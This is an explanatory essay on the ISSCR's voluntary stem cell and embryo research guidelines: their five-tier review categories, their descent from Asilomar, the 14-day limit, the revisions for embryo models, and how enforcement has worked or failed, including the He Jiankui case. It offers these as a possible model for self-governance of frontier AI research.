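# The ISSCR Stem Cell Guidelines and Tiered Review as a Model for Governing AI Research

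## What are the ISSCR guidelines, and why did scientists write them?

The ISSCR guidelines are voluntary rules for scientists who work with human stem cells and human embryos. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional society with no legal power, publishes them. Under the guidelines, scientists may do some experiments freely, need a specialized committee's approval for others, and should not do some at all. This is self-regulation, in which a profession or industry writes rules and applies them to itself, with or without law behind them. Such systems interest people concerned with artificial intelligence because frontier AI research, which builds or extends the most capable general-purpose AI models, happens mostly inside a few companies that write many of their own safety rules. People who look to biology for a precedent for AI usually pick the 1975 Asilomar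 conference on genetic engineering. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, held a meeting on AI principles at Asilomar. The stem cell guidelines have had less attention, although scientists have maintained and revised them since 2006.

The ISSCR's *Fundamental Ethical Principles* (2025), the opening chapter of the current guidelines, describes the guidelines as a complement to national legislation, not a replacement for it, and as guidance for research that no legislation covers.

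### The cells, and the quarrel over them

Five to seven days after fertilization, a human embryo is a hollow ball of cells called a blastocyst. Its outer layer attaches to the womb, and a cluster of about 10 to 25 cells inside would go on to form the body. Embryonic stem cells come from that inner cluster. They are pluripotent, meaning each can turn into any tissue of the body, and they multiply in large numbers in the laboratory. A single embryonic stem cell cannot grow into a person, because it cannot make the placenta and the other structures that support an embryo. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin reported the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, from a blastocyst that a couple had donated after infertility treatment. Researchers hoped to grow replacements for cells lost to Parkinson's disease, diabetes or spinal cord injury, and to study the earliest stages of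 human development.

Scientists have to destroy an embryo to harvest its stem cells. *Ethical issues in stem cell research and therapy*, a review, ranks the resulting argument among the hardest to resolve in research ethics. The National Academies' *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005) surveys the range of opinion in the United States. Some people hold that an embryo is the moral equal of a born person. Islam, Judaism and many Protestant denominations do not give it that standing in the first 40 days after conception, though they may still think it deserves more respect than other clumps of cells. The guidelines also record objections that do not depend on the embryo's exact status: that it is wrong to create an embryo in order to destroy it, that women could be exploited to meet the demand for eggs, that scientists should not mix human and animal cells, and that cloning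 for research could lead to a cloned child.

Scientists can now make pluripotent cells without an embryo. They use genes or chemicals to return an adult cell, such as a skin cell, to a pluripotent state, and the result is called an induced pluripotent stem cell. This avoids the central objection but not all of the others, because a researcher can still put these cells into an animal's brain or mix them into a human embryo.

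Stem cells of either kind can also be used to make a stem cell-based embryo model (embryo model for short), a three-dimensional structure that imitates part or all of an early embryo. According to *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026), current models mimic only some features of early development, and do so imperfectly. Scientists make these models without fertilizing an egg, so it is unclear whether rules about embryos should apply. This question gets harder as the models improve, and it is the reason for much of the recent revision of the guidelines.

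### The precedent at Asilomar

Biologists had restrained their own research before. In 1971 a controversy broke out over an experiment to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make rodent cells cancerous, into the bacterium *E. coli*. The technique, recombinant DNA, joins DNA from different organisms. Critics feared that altered bacteria would escape and spread through people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects.

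In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg convened a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that included James Watson and David Baltimore. That July they published an open letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria resistance genes of a type that their species did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The signatories asked only that scientists think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

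The letter also called for an international meeting. It took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 140 people came, mostly biologists, with some lawyers and physicians. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes the two principles they agreed on, that scientists should treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design and that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants then sorted experiments into classes and gave each class its own level of containment. The barriers included physical ones, such as the construction of the laboratory, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to live outside it.

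In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for the recombinant DNA work that it paid for. Scientists had observed the earlier moratorium for seven months with little to enforce it except the opinion of colleagues. Under the NIH guidelines, they could lose their grants. The National Academies later pointed out that this was a strong deterrent, because NIH and the National Science Foundation funded the vast majority of research biologists in the country.

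### Legal research that the government would not fund

Stem cell scientists in the United States were in nearly the opposite position. Since the mid-1990s, Congress had attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the annual health budget, barring federal money for any research that destroys a human embryo. In August 2001, President George W. Bush agreed to fund work on embryonic stem cell lines (populations of cells that each descend from one embryo), but only those that already existed that day. Officials first thought roughly 60 lines qualified, but by 2005 the figure was about 22. Researchers had grown all of them on a layer of mouse cells, which raised worries about exposing patients to animal viruses if the lines were used in treatments.

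None of this made the research illegal. Universities and companies kept deriving new lines with private money. State laws ranged from a complete ban to a California program that funded the work. Some general rules still applied, such as those protecting human research subjects, and the Food and Drug Administration had authority over any eventual therapy. But no regulation dealt specifically with embryonic stem cell research. By declining to fund most of it, the federal government had given up its usual means of supervising it. NIH had written ethical guidelines for stem cell grants under President Clinton, but the Bush administration decided that it no longer needed them.

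The National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise on science under a congressional charter, stepped in despite having little faith in voluntary restraint. In a 2002 report, a National Academies committee had called for a legally enforceable ban on reproductive cloning. It judged that a voluntary moratorium would probably fail because private fertility clinics had the technology and no federal grants to lose. A law like Britain's was not available for stem cell research in the United States, so the choice was between rules written by scientists and no specific rules at all.

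The MIT biologist Richard Hynes and the University of Virginia bioethicist Jonathan Moreno chaired the ten-member committee that wrote the 2005 guidelines. In *The National Academies' Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem-Cell Research*, Moreno (2005) describes eight months of deliberation by scientists, physicians, lawyers, ethicists, a social scientist and a private citizen. They mainly recommended that every institution doing this research set up an Embryonic Stem Cell Research Oversight (ESCRO) committee that included biologists, legal and ethical experts, and members of the public. The ESCRO committee would have to approve any attempt to derive a new stem cell line, regardless of who funded it. The guidelines also said that nobody should grow a research embryo for more than 14 days, pay embryo donors, or breed an animal that had received human embryonic stem cells. Compliance was voluntary,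 but the committee called on funders, journals and research institutions to insist on it, according to the report's announcement, *Guidelines Released for Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (National Academies, 2005).

The committee was concerned for embryos and donors, but it was open about also wanting to show the public and Congress that scientists were "capable of self-regulation while moving forward with this important research". It presumed that the work was important and would happen, and did not reopen the question of whether anyone should do it. Someone who believes that destroying a blastocyst kills a person would find little comfort in a review committee that approves the destruction after careful review. The National Academies committee answered that a society can respect this belief without prohibiting the research, by building institutions that take the embryo's special status seriously.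 That position is defensible in a divided country, but the people who took it wanted the research to continue.

### Five ISSCR texts

American guidelines were of limited use because stem cell scientists collaborated across borders and worked under very different laws. The ISSCR was the obvious body to write international ones. According to *100 plus years of stem cell research*, a history of the field and the society, Leonard Zon started the ISSCR early in the century because stem cell scientists had no organized international forum for exchanging results or discussing ethics. The society held its first annual meeting in 2003, and by 2021 it had nearly 4,000 members in more than 65 countries.

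A task force led by George Daley of Children's Hospital Boston, with experts from 14 countries, wrote the first text, the ISSCR's *Guidelines for the Conduct of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2006). It covered embryonic stem cells, the early embryos they come from, and experiments that put human pluripotent cells into animals. It also introduced the three categories of research that the ISSCR still uses in modified form. In the ISSCR announcement, Daley called the effort "self-governance".

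Two years later, in 2008, the ISSCR issued guidelines for clinical translation, the process of turning a laboratory finding into a treatment, along with advice for patients considering stem cell therapies. Accounts of who led this work differ slightly. The ISSCR's *Guidelines for translating stem cell therapies from the lab to the bedside* (2008), which announced the draft, lists Olle Lindvall as chair and the bioethicist Insoo Hyun as co-chair, while the society's 2016 paper mentions only Hyun.

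The 2016 revision merged the two documents. In *Setting Global Standards for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation*, Daley, Hyun and colleagues describe a task force of 25 people from nine countries, chaired by the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University. The task force opened a draft to public comment for three months and heard from 85 individuals and organizations. It extended specialized review to all research on human embryos, including work such as genome editing that might involve no stem cells. It also exempted the making of induced pluripotent cells, which it thought did not raise the same sensitivities.

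By 2021, researchers were growing embryos for longer and building embryo models, and they had made progress towards producing eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* cites these advances as the reason for convening a new working group. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute in London chaired the whole revision, which took two years. The ISSCR (2021) had scientists and ethicists from 14 countries review the text before publication.

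The current version, 1.2, dates from August 2025. The ISSCR (2025) changed only the sections on embryo models and left the rest as it was in 2021. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the change. Its last author, the developmental biologist Janet Rossant, sat on the National Academies committee in 2005 and on Daley's task force in 2006.

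### Did the guidelines descend from Asilomar?

Documents support part of the lineage from Asilomar to the ISSCR guidelines. In 2005 the National Academies committee called Asilomar perhaps the "archetype" of self-regulation in the life sciences and urged scientists to write their own rules in its spirit. The committee mistakenly said that the moratorium emerged from the conference, when the moratorium letter had called for the conference. The link between the committee's 2005 guidelines and the ISSCR's is even better documented. Daley's task force acknowledged that it had borrowed "extensively" from the principles and language of the 2005 guidelines, and Hynes and Rossant both contributed to its work. The ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities*, the current guidelines' chapter on laboratory work, still lists the ESCRO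 committees of 2005 alongside their successors from 2006 and 2016.

The guidelines inherited from Asilomar mainly the idea that scientists can and should write rules for their own field before anyone forces them to. Most of the content came from elsewhere. The 2006 task force credited the National Academies, California's stem cell agency and an international consensus statement as sources, and it placed its work in the tradition of the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, which protect people in medical experiments. A federal ethics board's 1979 report on in vitro fertilization had already proposed a 14-day limit on growing embryos.

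The practice of sorting experiments into classes probably did not come from Asilomar, although participants there had done much the same. The 2006 task force said its categories were needed to make practice consistent across countries and to clarify which projects required review. It did not mention containment levels. Claims that a practice descends from Asilomar call for some caution in general. *Governing with public engagement*, a study of how scientists and governments have handled human genome editing, observes that Berg, Baltimore and others trace the field's precedents to the conference partly to tell a story about scientists taking responsibility.

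The two sets of rules also address different concerns. The danger at Asilomar was physical, because a bacterium might escape and make people ill. Scientists could estimate that risk, build barriers in proportion to it, and relax them if experiments showed the risk was lower than estimated. Stem cell research has physical risks too, above all for patients in clinical trials, but the rules for laboratory work deal largely with the moral status of embryos and the consent of the people who donate them. Experiments cannot settle an embryo's moral status, and laboratory barriers cannot protect it from research that destroys it. A stem cell committee therefore has to ask whether the purpose is good enough and whether the scientist could achieve it some other way. Any fixed limits it sets rest more on agreement than on measurement.

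## How does the tiered system sort an experiment, and how do its lines move?

The ISSCR sorts an experiment mainly by what the scientist makes and does with it, and less by the technique. For example, scientists who turn stem cells into human eggs only have to report the work if they leave the eggs unfertilized. If they fertilize the eggs and study the embryos in a dish, they need approval in advance. They should not yet use such eggs to start a pregnancy, and they should not put the embryos into an animal's womb at all.

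For sensitive work, the guidelines call for a specialized oversight process, meaning a scientific and ethical review by a committee or a combination of bodies. The ISSCR uses five classes to settle how much of that review an experiment gets:

| Category | What happens, and on what test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Ordinary laboratory committees confirm that the work needs no specialized review | Turning stem cells into nerve cells in a dish |
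| 1B | The scientist reports the work to the specialized oversight body, which does not normally review it further | Making human eggs or sperm from stem cells without fertilization |
| 2 | The specialized oversight body must approve the work first and monitor it afterwards | Growing a 3D embryo model, with a fixed time limit and regular reports |
| 3A | Nobody should do it at present, because it is unsafe or raises unresolved ethical issues | Placing a gene-edited embryo in a uterus |
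| 3B | Nobody should do it, because a broad international consensus holds that it lacks a compelling scientific rationale, or because people widely consider it unethical | Placing an embryo model in a uterus |

### What the reviewers ask

Category 1A exempts most everyday stem cell research from specialized review, including work that grows organoids, which are small tissues that imitate an organ. A biosafety or animal research committee may still have to review the project. If scientists want to put human stem cells into an animal's brain, the ISSCR wants someone with stem cell expertise to join the animal committee's review.

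Category 1B is small. Besides work on eggs and sperm, it contains experiments that mix human stem cells into an animal embryo and keep it in a dish. Reporting lets the oversight committee spot projects that may need full review later. For example, an unfertilized egg can occasionally start developing by itself, and the 2021 working group paper *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* suggested that scientists report this so that the committee can decide whether the project still belongs in 1B. However, the ISSCR defines 1B research as reportable but only encourages scientists to report it "when possible".

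Scientists need permission for Category 2 research, which includes all research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, creating embryos for research, editing an embryo's genes in a dish and deriving new embryonic stem cell lines. Reviewers ask whether the science is sound and whether the goal justifies using such sensitive material. They also check the team's expertise. Anyone building embryo models should have earlier experience with embryo culture and stem cells in animals. Applicants must discuss alternative methods and explain why an animal model would not be adequate. If they use embryos, they must justify the number and use no more than the objective requires.

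For the embryo model in the table, the scientist must also explain why a less complex model would not be enough to answer the question, and propose a time limit tied to the stage of development under study. The committee then receives regular reports and can consider an extension only if the scientist has kept it up to date. The ISSCR rules out open-ended experiments on these models.

### "Not yet" and "no"

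Categories 3A and 3B have the same practical effect today, but they differ in what the ISSCR expects of the future. It accepts that there may be good reasons to do the work in 3A. Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that later generations can inherit, might be the only way for some couples to have a genetically related child without a harmful gene variant. Eggs or sperm grown from stem cells might help people left infertile by childhood cancer treatment. The objection to both procedures is that nobody has shown them to be safe, and that the ethical and regulatory questions are still open.

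The ISSCR offers no such prospect for category 3B, which includes reproductive cloning, breeding animals that may carry human eggs or sperm, and transferring an embryo with both human and animal cells into the womb of a woman or an ape.

An experiment can involve a pregnancy without falling under Category 3. For example, a committee can approve a pregnancy after mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors combine the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor egg's healthy mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy). If scientists edited the DNA inside the mitochondria, the pregnancy would fall under Category 3A, because the ISSCR thinks too little is known about whether such editing is safe.

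Before 2021, a single category covered all the research that scientists should not do. Splitting that category made the guidelines more informative, because researchers can now tell a postponed experiment from a rejected one. But the ISSCR does not specify how much evidence would move an experiment out of 3A, the category for postponed experiments, or who would decide that the ethical questions had been resolved. People who think heritable editing is wrong in principle may reasonably object that the ISSCR has already rejected their view by classifying it as "not yet" permitted.

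### The 14-day limit

The best-known line in embryo research, the 14-day limit, is older than the ISSCR. A US federal ethics board proposed it in 1979, influenced by the fact that an embryo finishes implanting in the womb at about that age. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reached the same limit but based it on the primitive streak, a band of cells that appears at about day 14 and marks the start of the embryo's body plan. After that, an embryo can no longer split into twins, and its nervous system soon begins to form. Parliament made the limit law in 1990.

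The 2021 working group called the limit "somewhat arbitrary" and a compromise between people with deeply held and conflicting beliefs about embryos. It was also an easy promise for scientists to make, because for decades they couldn't keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week and so couldn't have broken it.

That changed in 2016, when researchers grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Josephine Johnston of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, and two co-authors asked for the limit to be re-examined. The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a “Line in the Sand” Limiting Human Embryo Research* quotes their warning that the science was on a "collision course" with the limit. The ISSCR's 2016 guidelines still kept research beyond 14 days on the prohibited list. Other scientists then grew monkey embryos for up to 21 days, which suggested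 that human embryos could also be grown for longer.

The 2021 working group debated the limit during 14 months of discussions. Most members wanted to extend it and some dissented, but all of them eventually agreed to take longer culture off the prohibited list. They did so mainly because researchers knew little about the period between the second and fourth weeks of development, when many pregnancies fail and some heart and neural tube defects begin, and needed real embryos of that age to check whether embryo models were accurate. Accurate models could later reduce the need for embryos. The group also did not want to wait for the next revision of the guidelines to start a public discussion, because the ISSCR re-evaluated them only every five years.

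The group also recorded arguments for waiting. Scientists had only just gained access to the second week of development and still had much to learn from it. They had not yet shown the public what the original compromise had produced, either in knowledge of the first seven days or in better medical care. The group warned against assuming that the public would support an extension.

The resulting rule is more cautious than a repeal. The ISSCR calls on national academies, funders, regulators and scientific societies to lead public conversations about longer embryo culture. If a jurisdiction's public broadly supports the research, and local law and policy allow it, an oversight body may consider whether a particular project justifies going past 14 days. This resembles a Category 3A entry, since scientists should wait until certain conditions hold, but the ISSCR did not place it in that category.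 Category 2 explicitly lists embryo culture only up to the old 14-day limit.

Johnston, the philosopher Françoise Baylis and the law professor Henry Greely objected within weeks. In a letter to *Nature*, *ISSCR: grave omission of age limit for embryo research* (2021), they pointed out that the society had dropped one limit without proposing another. They disagreed about the ethics of embryo research, and Johnston had called five years earlier for the rule to be re-examined. They argued that an embryo at some point becomes too developed to use in research, and that scientists should acknowledge this even if they cannot agree on when it happens. They admitted that a new limit would be hard to define and defend.

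The objection is strong. The ISSCR could reply that it left the number of days to each country, and many countries still forbid research past 14 days. But its guidelines are also meant for places that have no law on this. There, requiring that local policy permit the research may not rule anything out. Scientists would need only broad public support, which the ISSCR does not explain how to measure, and approval from a committee that has no upper limit to apply.

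Other bodies have since proposed specific limits on how long embryos may be grown. The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in 2024. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, recommended 30 days. These limits are close to what the 2021 working group estimated scientists would need to study the early nervous system, heart and other organs, which was growing embryos to about day 26 to 30.

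The Nuffield review closely resembled the public conversation that the ISSCR asked for. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, members of the public explored three possible futures for the rule through fictional encounters, including one in which a woman and her aunt, a doctor, discuss research into recurrent miscarriage. A citizens' summit included 110 people. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the ISSCR's 2021 revision, welcomed the recommendation.

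Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, was much less impressed. She noted that the participants had learned about the likely benefits from scientists, who stood to gain most from a longer limit and whose earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now looked exaggerated. She wondered whether the 14-day rule had ever been a moral constraint, or only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". The history partly supports her. For decades the limit barely restricted scientists' research, and the ISSCR stopped treating it as a prohibition five years after the first experiments that came close to it. But the researchers who ran those experiments in 2016 did stop to respect the limit, and the ISSCR's change did not override national laws.

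### Embryo models and the wrong test

A limit counted in days from fertilization makes little sense for embryo models, which begin without fertilization. The ISSCR's 2016 guidelines used "organismal potential", roughly the capacity to develop into a whole organism, but the 2021 working group found this hard to define and replaced it with a distinction between integrated and non-integrated models.

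An integrated model contained both the cells that form the embryo and the supporting tissues around it, such as those that give rise to the placenta and yolk sac. It might realistically develop further as a whole with more time in culture. The ISSCR put these models in Category 2, without a 14-day limit. A non-integrated model imitated only part of an embryo, and scientists just had to report it under Category 1B. In 2021 the only human models that counted as integrated were blastoids, which imitate the blastocyst.

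Within a few years researchers had built models that skipped the blastocyst stage and began around the time of implantation. Some formed a primitive streak and a yolk sac, and similar mouse models developed the beginnings of a heart and nervous system. According to Clark and colleagues, a model did not always need the precursors of the placenta to become organized in this way. Even simple models called gastruloids could form complex structures if scientists supplied the chemical signals that the missing tissues would normally provide. A model's cell types were therefore an unreliable guide to what it could become, but the 2021 rule relied on them, so some of the most embryo-like models could count as non-integrated and avoid full review.

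In August 2025 the ISSCR abandoned the distinction. Every human embryo model with an organized three-dimensional structure now goes to Category 2, whether or not it has supporting tissues, and the depth of review depends on its complexity. Gastruloids therefore moved up from 1B. The revision also relaxed the rules for the simplest work, moving flat colonies of cells on patterned surfaces down from 1B to 1A.

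The ISSCR also added a prohibition to Category 3B. It had already barred placing an embryo model in a uterus, and it now bars growing one to viability in an artificial system. Clark and colleagues had proposed this because commercial and other groups were raising the possibility. Nobody can do it yet, so scientists again give up little by promising not to. Oddly, the ISSCR has no matching entry for growing a real embryo to viability outside the body.

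The new test also leaves some cases unclear. In *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, Lewis and Holm (2026) welcome the change but point out that Category 1A still exempts three-dimensional models of a specific stage or structure. Clark and colleagues listed examples of Category 2 models. The guidelines do not include that list or explain when a partial model becomes embryo-like enough for Category 2, so two committees could classify the same structure differently.

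Lewis and Holm also worry about projects split across several protocols. One protocol might develop placental tissue and another an artificial womb lining, both exempt, before a third combined them with an embryo model. Since committees usually review one protocol at a time, the specialized body might hear of the plan late. They suggest that scientists consult it once they plan a step that would make a model substantially more complete. The loophole they describe is a possibility, not a known case of abuse, but a brief consultation would close it with little effort.

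Their other complaint is that the ISSCR demands time limits for embryo models without explaining which ethical principle the limits serve. This is harder to fix, and a committee that does not know why a limit exists will struggle to decide when to extend it.

### How quickly can the rules change?

A 2025 meeting at Asilomar covered neural organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. One complaint there was that scientific societies update their guidelines too slowly. The embryo model revision seems at first to answer this complaint well, because the working group published its paper on 10 June 2025 and the ISSCR adopted the changes in August.

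BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis* reports that a year of deliberation preceded those two months. Many of the models that undermined the 2021 distinction had appeared by 2023, and a group in Britain published its own code of practice in 2024. Scientists and committees therefore spent about two years with a test that no longer worked well. That is slow for this field, though much faster than waiting for the next full revision.

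The ISSCR kept the revision quick by reopening only one subject, and it intends to use the same approach again (ISSCR, 2025). A quick revision by a small group has a drawback, however. Lewis and Holm note that the experts who write such rules may also have to follow them, which makes it more important to publish the reasoning and manage conflicts of interest. They do not allege misconduct.

The complaint has more force for neural organoids themselves. The ISSCR's 2025 text repeats word for word its 2021 position that there is no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in these tissues that would justify specialized review. That position may still be correct, and the ISSCR does tell researchers to watch for ethical issues as organoids become more complex. But others have begun to write more detailed guidance. In October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New UK Stakeholder Alliance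 on neural organoid research formed* announced a British effort to develop such guidance.

The University of Melbourne's *Ethical issues in human embryos research shape new global guidelines* noted in 2021 that the five-year cycle pointed to another full review in 2026. The August 2025 text was still in force when Lewis and Holm published their criticisms in July 2026.

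## What makes researchers comply, and where has the system failed?

The ISSCR cannot fine a scientist, close a laboratory or withdraw a license, so it relies on other organizations that control something a researcher needs, such as laboratory space, money or publication. Its current guidelines leave enforcement to "academic, professional, and institutional self-regulation".

The ISSCR does control its own annual meeting, and in its instructions for 2026 it warned that it might reject abstracts that did not adhere to the principles in the guidelines. The New York Stem Cell Foundation, a separate organization, was stricter. Its *2023 Abstract Submission Agreement* (2023) required anyone submitting an abstract to formally state that the work followed the ISSCR guidelines, and it committed the organizers to rejecting any work that did not. Both penalties are mild for a serious breach, because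 the scientist loses only a chance to present finished research.

### The oversight committee

The scientist's own institution provides a stronger check by reviewing the experiment before it begins. The ISSCR wants the oversight committee to include scientists or physicians who know the field, ethicists, people familiar with local law, and community members who do not work for the institution. Members should not be working on the project themselves, and they have to disclose financial and other conflicts of interest. The committee tells researchers which category their work belongs to, decides whether they may do it, reviews it periodically, and checks where the stem cell lines came from. A scientist who goes ahead after the committee refuses could lose their laboratory or their job.

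The ISSCR asks that community members be impartial and know both community standards and the needs of patients who might benefit from stem cell research. It does not ask for anyone who can speak for people opposed to embryo research.

How these committees work in practice is hard to study. The anthropologist Rachel Douglas-Jones notes in *Convene, represent, deliberate?* that only California and Connecticut required them, so universities in other American states set them up by choice. In 2007 two researchers at the University of Connecticut approached 118 institutions to find out who sat on their committees. Thirty took part, but only four answered the question about lay members, and two of those four had one.

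In 2013 Douglas-Jones interviewed 18 members of stem cell and other ethics committees at three American universities. She could not get permission to watch their meetings or read the minutes. One committee kept its members' names off the internet, which its administrator thought was because of death threats in the early days. A lawyer on that committee objected to its confidentiality rule. She believed universities appointed non-scientists partly to reassure the public, yet the rule would stop her from warning anyone if she saw something alarming.

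Only one person Douglas-Jones interviewed described himself as a layperson. He had two degrees from the university and had joined his committee through a friend. At the start he heard that stem cell research was allowable "within bounds", and that he was there to discuss the bounds. He thought ideal oversight would include asking people in churches and clubs for their opinions, which his committee never did. Another member said there was a lot of emphasis on protecting the scientists and keeping things from going public.

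These interviews are too few to show how committees generally decide, but they fit the National Academies' original aim of letting contested research go ahead under supervision. A committee with that aim can catch a badly justified project but is much less likely to conclude that a whole line of research should stop.

Scholars have studied the committees that review animal experiments more closely than they have studied stem cell committees. *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, a review of those studies, reports that biomedical researchers and veterinarians were overrepresented, and that some members took part to keep the committee from obstructing their own research. Stem cell committees may be better, but they draw members from the same universities and many of the same professions.

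### Grants and journals

Funders can apply pressure before and during a project. The ISSCR asks grant applicants to document that their work complies with local rules and with the guidelines or an equivalent, and asks funders to require this. California's stem cell agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), went further and wrote its own regulations. As *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* explains, CIRM requires each institution to have a committee that reviews, approves and oversees the stem cell research it funds. The agency mostly set standards for what institutions should achieve and let them decide how, because nobody yet had much experience overseeing this research.

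A laboratory that depends on such a grant has a strong reason to comply. The pressure is weaker for American research that destroys embryos, since there is no federal grant to withhold. A company or a rich donor can pay for the work without asking a committee for approval.

Journals can influence compliance at the end of the research process, when researchers seek to publish. In May 2018 *Nature* announced that it would require papers on human embryos, eggs or sperm to describe the ethical oversight of the work and how donors consented. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Leading scientific journal formalises ethics standards for human-embryo and stem cell papers* (2018) adds that an independent ethicist would assess especially sensitive papers, including any on editing the genomes of human embryos. The journal encouraged researchers to follow the ISSCR guidelines but did not make this a condition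 of publication.

Other publishers also require committee approval but only encourage authors to follow the ISSCR guidelines. Under Palgrave's *Research involving human embryos, gametes, and stem cells*, authors must name the committee that approved their experiments, and the journal may ask for copies of the approval. In 2024, Palgrave was still encouraging authors to follow the 2016 edition of the guidelines, which the ISSCR had replaced in 2021.

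Since 2025 the ISSCR has also recommended that researchers who publish papers or preprints on embryo models state which category their work falls under and show that they understand the local law. Clark and colleagues, who proposed this, wanted more detail for Category 2 work, including how long the committee had allowed the model to be grown and why a simpler model would not do. A journal editor can insist on such a statement. Scientists post preprints online before peer review, usually without an editor who could require one, so compliance there depends mostly on the author's goodwill.

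Many authors already make statements of this kind. *Self-patterning of human stem cells into post-implantation lineages* reports that Yale's oversight committee approved the study's embryo models in compliance with the 2016 and 2021 ISSCR guidelines and Connecticut policy. A group in Saudi Arabia went beyond what the guidelines require. Its paper, *A single small molecule-based human embryo model reveals V-ATPase requirement*, reports growing blastoids for no more than 10 days and cites the 14-day rule for embryos, which the ISSCR does not apply to models. The biosafety and bioethics committee at the group's university acted as the stem cell committee.

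When a journal refuses to publish a study, the scientist can lose years of work and the credit for a discovery. But the refusal comes after the experiment, too late to protect an embryo or a child, and the threat of it deters only people who want to publish.

### Where the law takes over

Legislators can turn voluntary rules into binding ones, as they did in Britain. In 1985, a year after Mary Warnock's committee recommended a statutory regulator, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority to approve embryo research until Parliament acted. Like the ISSCR, it had no legal power. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and a statutory authority took over licensing in 1991. Anyone in Britain who now experiments on a human embryo without a license commits a crime, even if the ISSCR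 guidelines permit the experiment.

Britain is relying on voluntary rules again for embryo models, because Parliament wrote the law with embryos in mind. Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, and a charity called the Progress Educational Trust published a code of practice for the models in 2024. *Regulating stem cell–based embryo model research in Japan* describes how the organizers consulted the public through dialogues, surveys and community events. A year later, in BioNews' *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended*, the chair of the group that wrote the code said its members were still seeking funding to implement it.

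Japan has separate guidelines and laws for much of the research that the ISSCR covers, according to *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines*. Government reports on embryo models follow the ISSCR's position but do not have the force of statute. The ISSCR has therefore influenced national policy in Japan, where it has no authority.

In the United States, no federal rule requires oversight of human embryo research, except for work intended for treatments, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* lists China and India among the other countries without a national authority for embryo research. The ISSCR's voluntary guidelines matter most in these countries, where they also have the least support.

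### The He Jiankui case

The worst known breach came two years after a writer of the ISSCR's 2016 guidelines defended self-regulation. The guidelines allowed scientists to edit the genes of embryos in a dish under rigorous review, but kept the ban on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. According to BioNews' *Stem cell scientists issue new guidelines to cover embryo editing*, their writers hoped to avoid calls for strict laws that could impede research. One of them, the bioengineer Charles Murry, told *Nature* that "self-regulation is the best form of regulation", a remark also quoted in The Scientist's *Stem cell rules tackle human embryo editing*.

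He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, was by then planning to make edited babies. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to alter a gene called CCR5 in their embryos. The gene encodes a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter a cell. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child followed. The public found out in November 2018, after a journalist discovered the trial's registration and He announced the births in online videos, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong.

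The medical case for the experiment was poor, because doctors have other ways to prevent a father from passing on HIV. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* also describes serious problems with consent. He offered the parents fertility treatment, care and allowances worth $40,000 in total, and did not explain the technical terms or tell them about the alternatives. The experiment also went against the first international summit on gene editing, whose organizers said in 2015 that clinical use would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. He also broke some of the ethical principles he had written himself.

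None of the usual pressures stopped He Jiankui. Chinese investigators concluded that he had used a forged ethics approval, so committee review failed. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* points out that it is still unclear how far companies and institutions supported him. Journals could not stop him because the children were born before he published anything about them.

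His colleagues might have stopped him. *Making sense of it all*, an ethical analysis of the case, notes that many members of the international research community knew of his intentions. Self-regulation depends on such people because they are the first to hear of a prohibited experiment. The enforcement section of the ISSCR's laboratory guidelines gives duties to grant applicants, funders, senior authors, institutions and editors, but still gives none to a scientist who learns that a colleague plans to break the rules.

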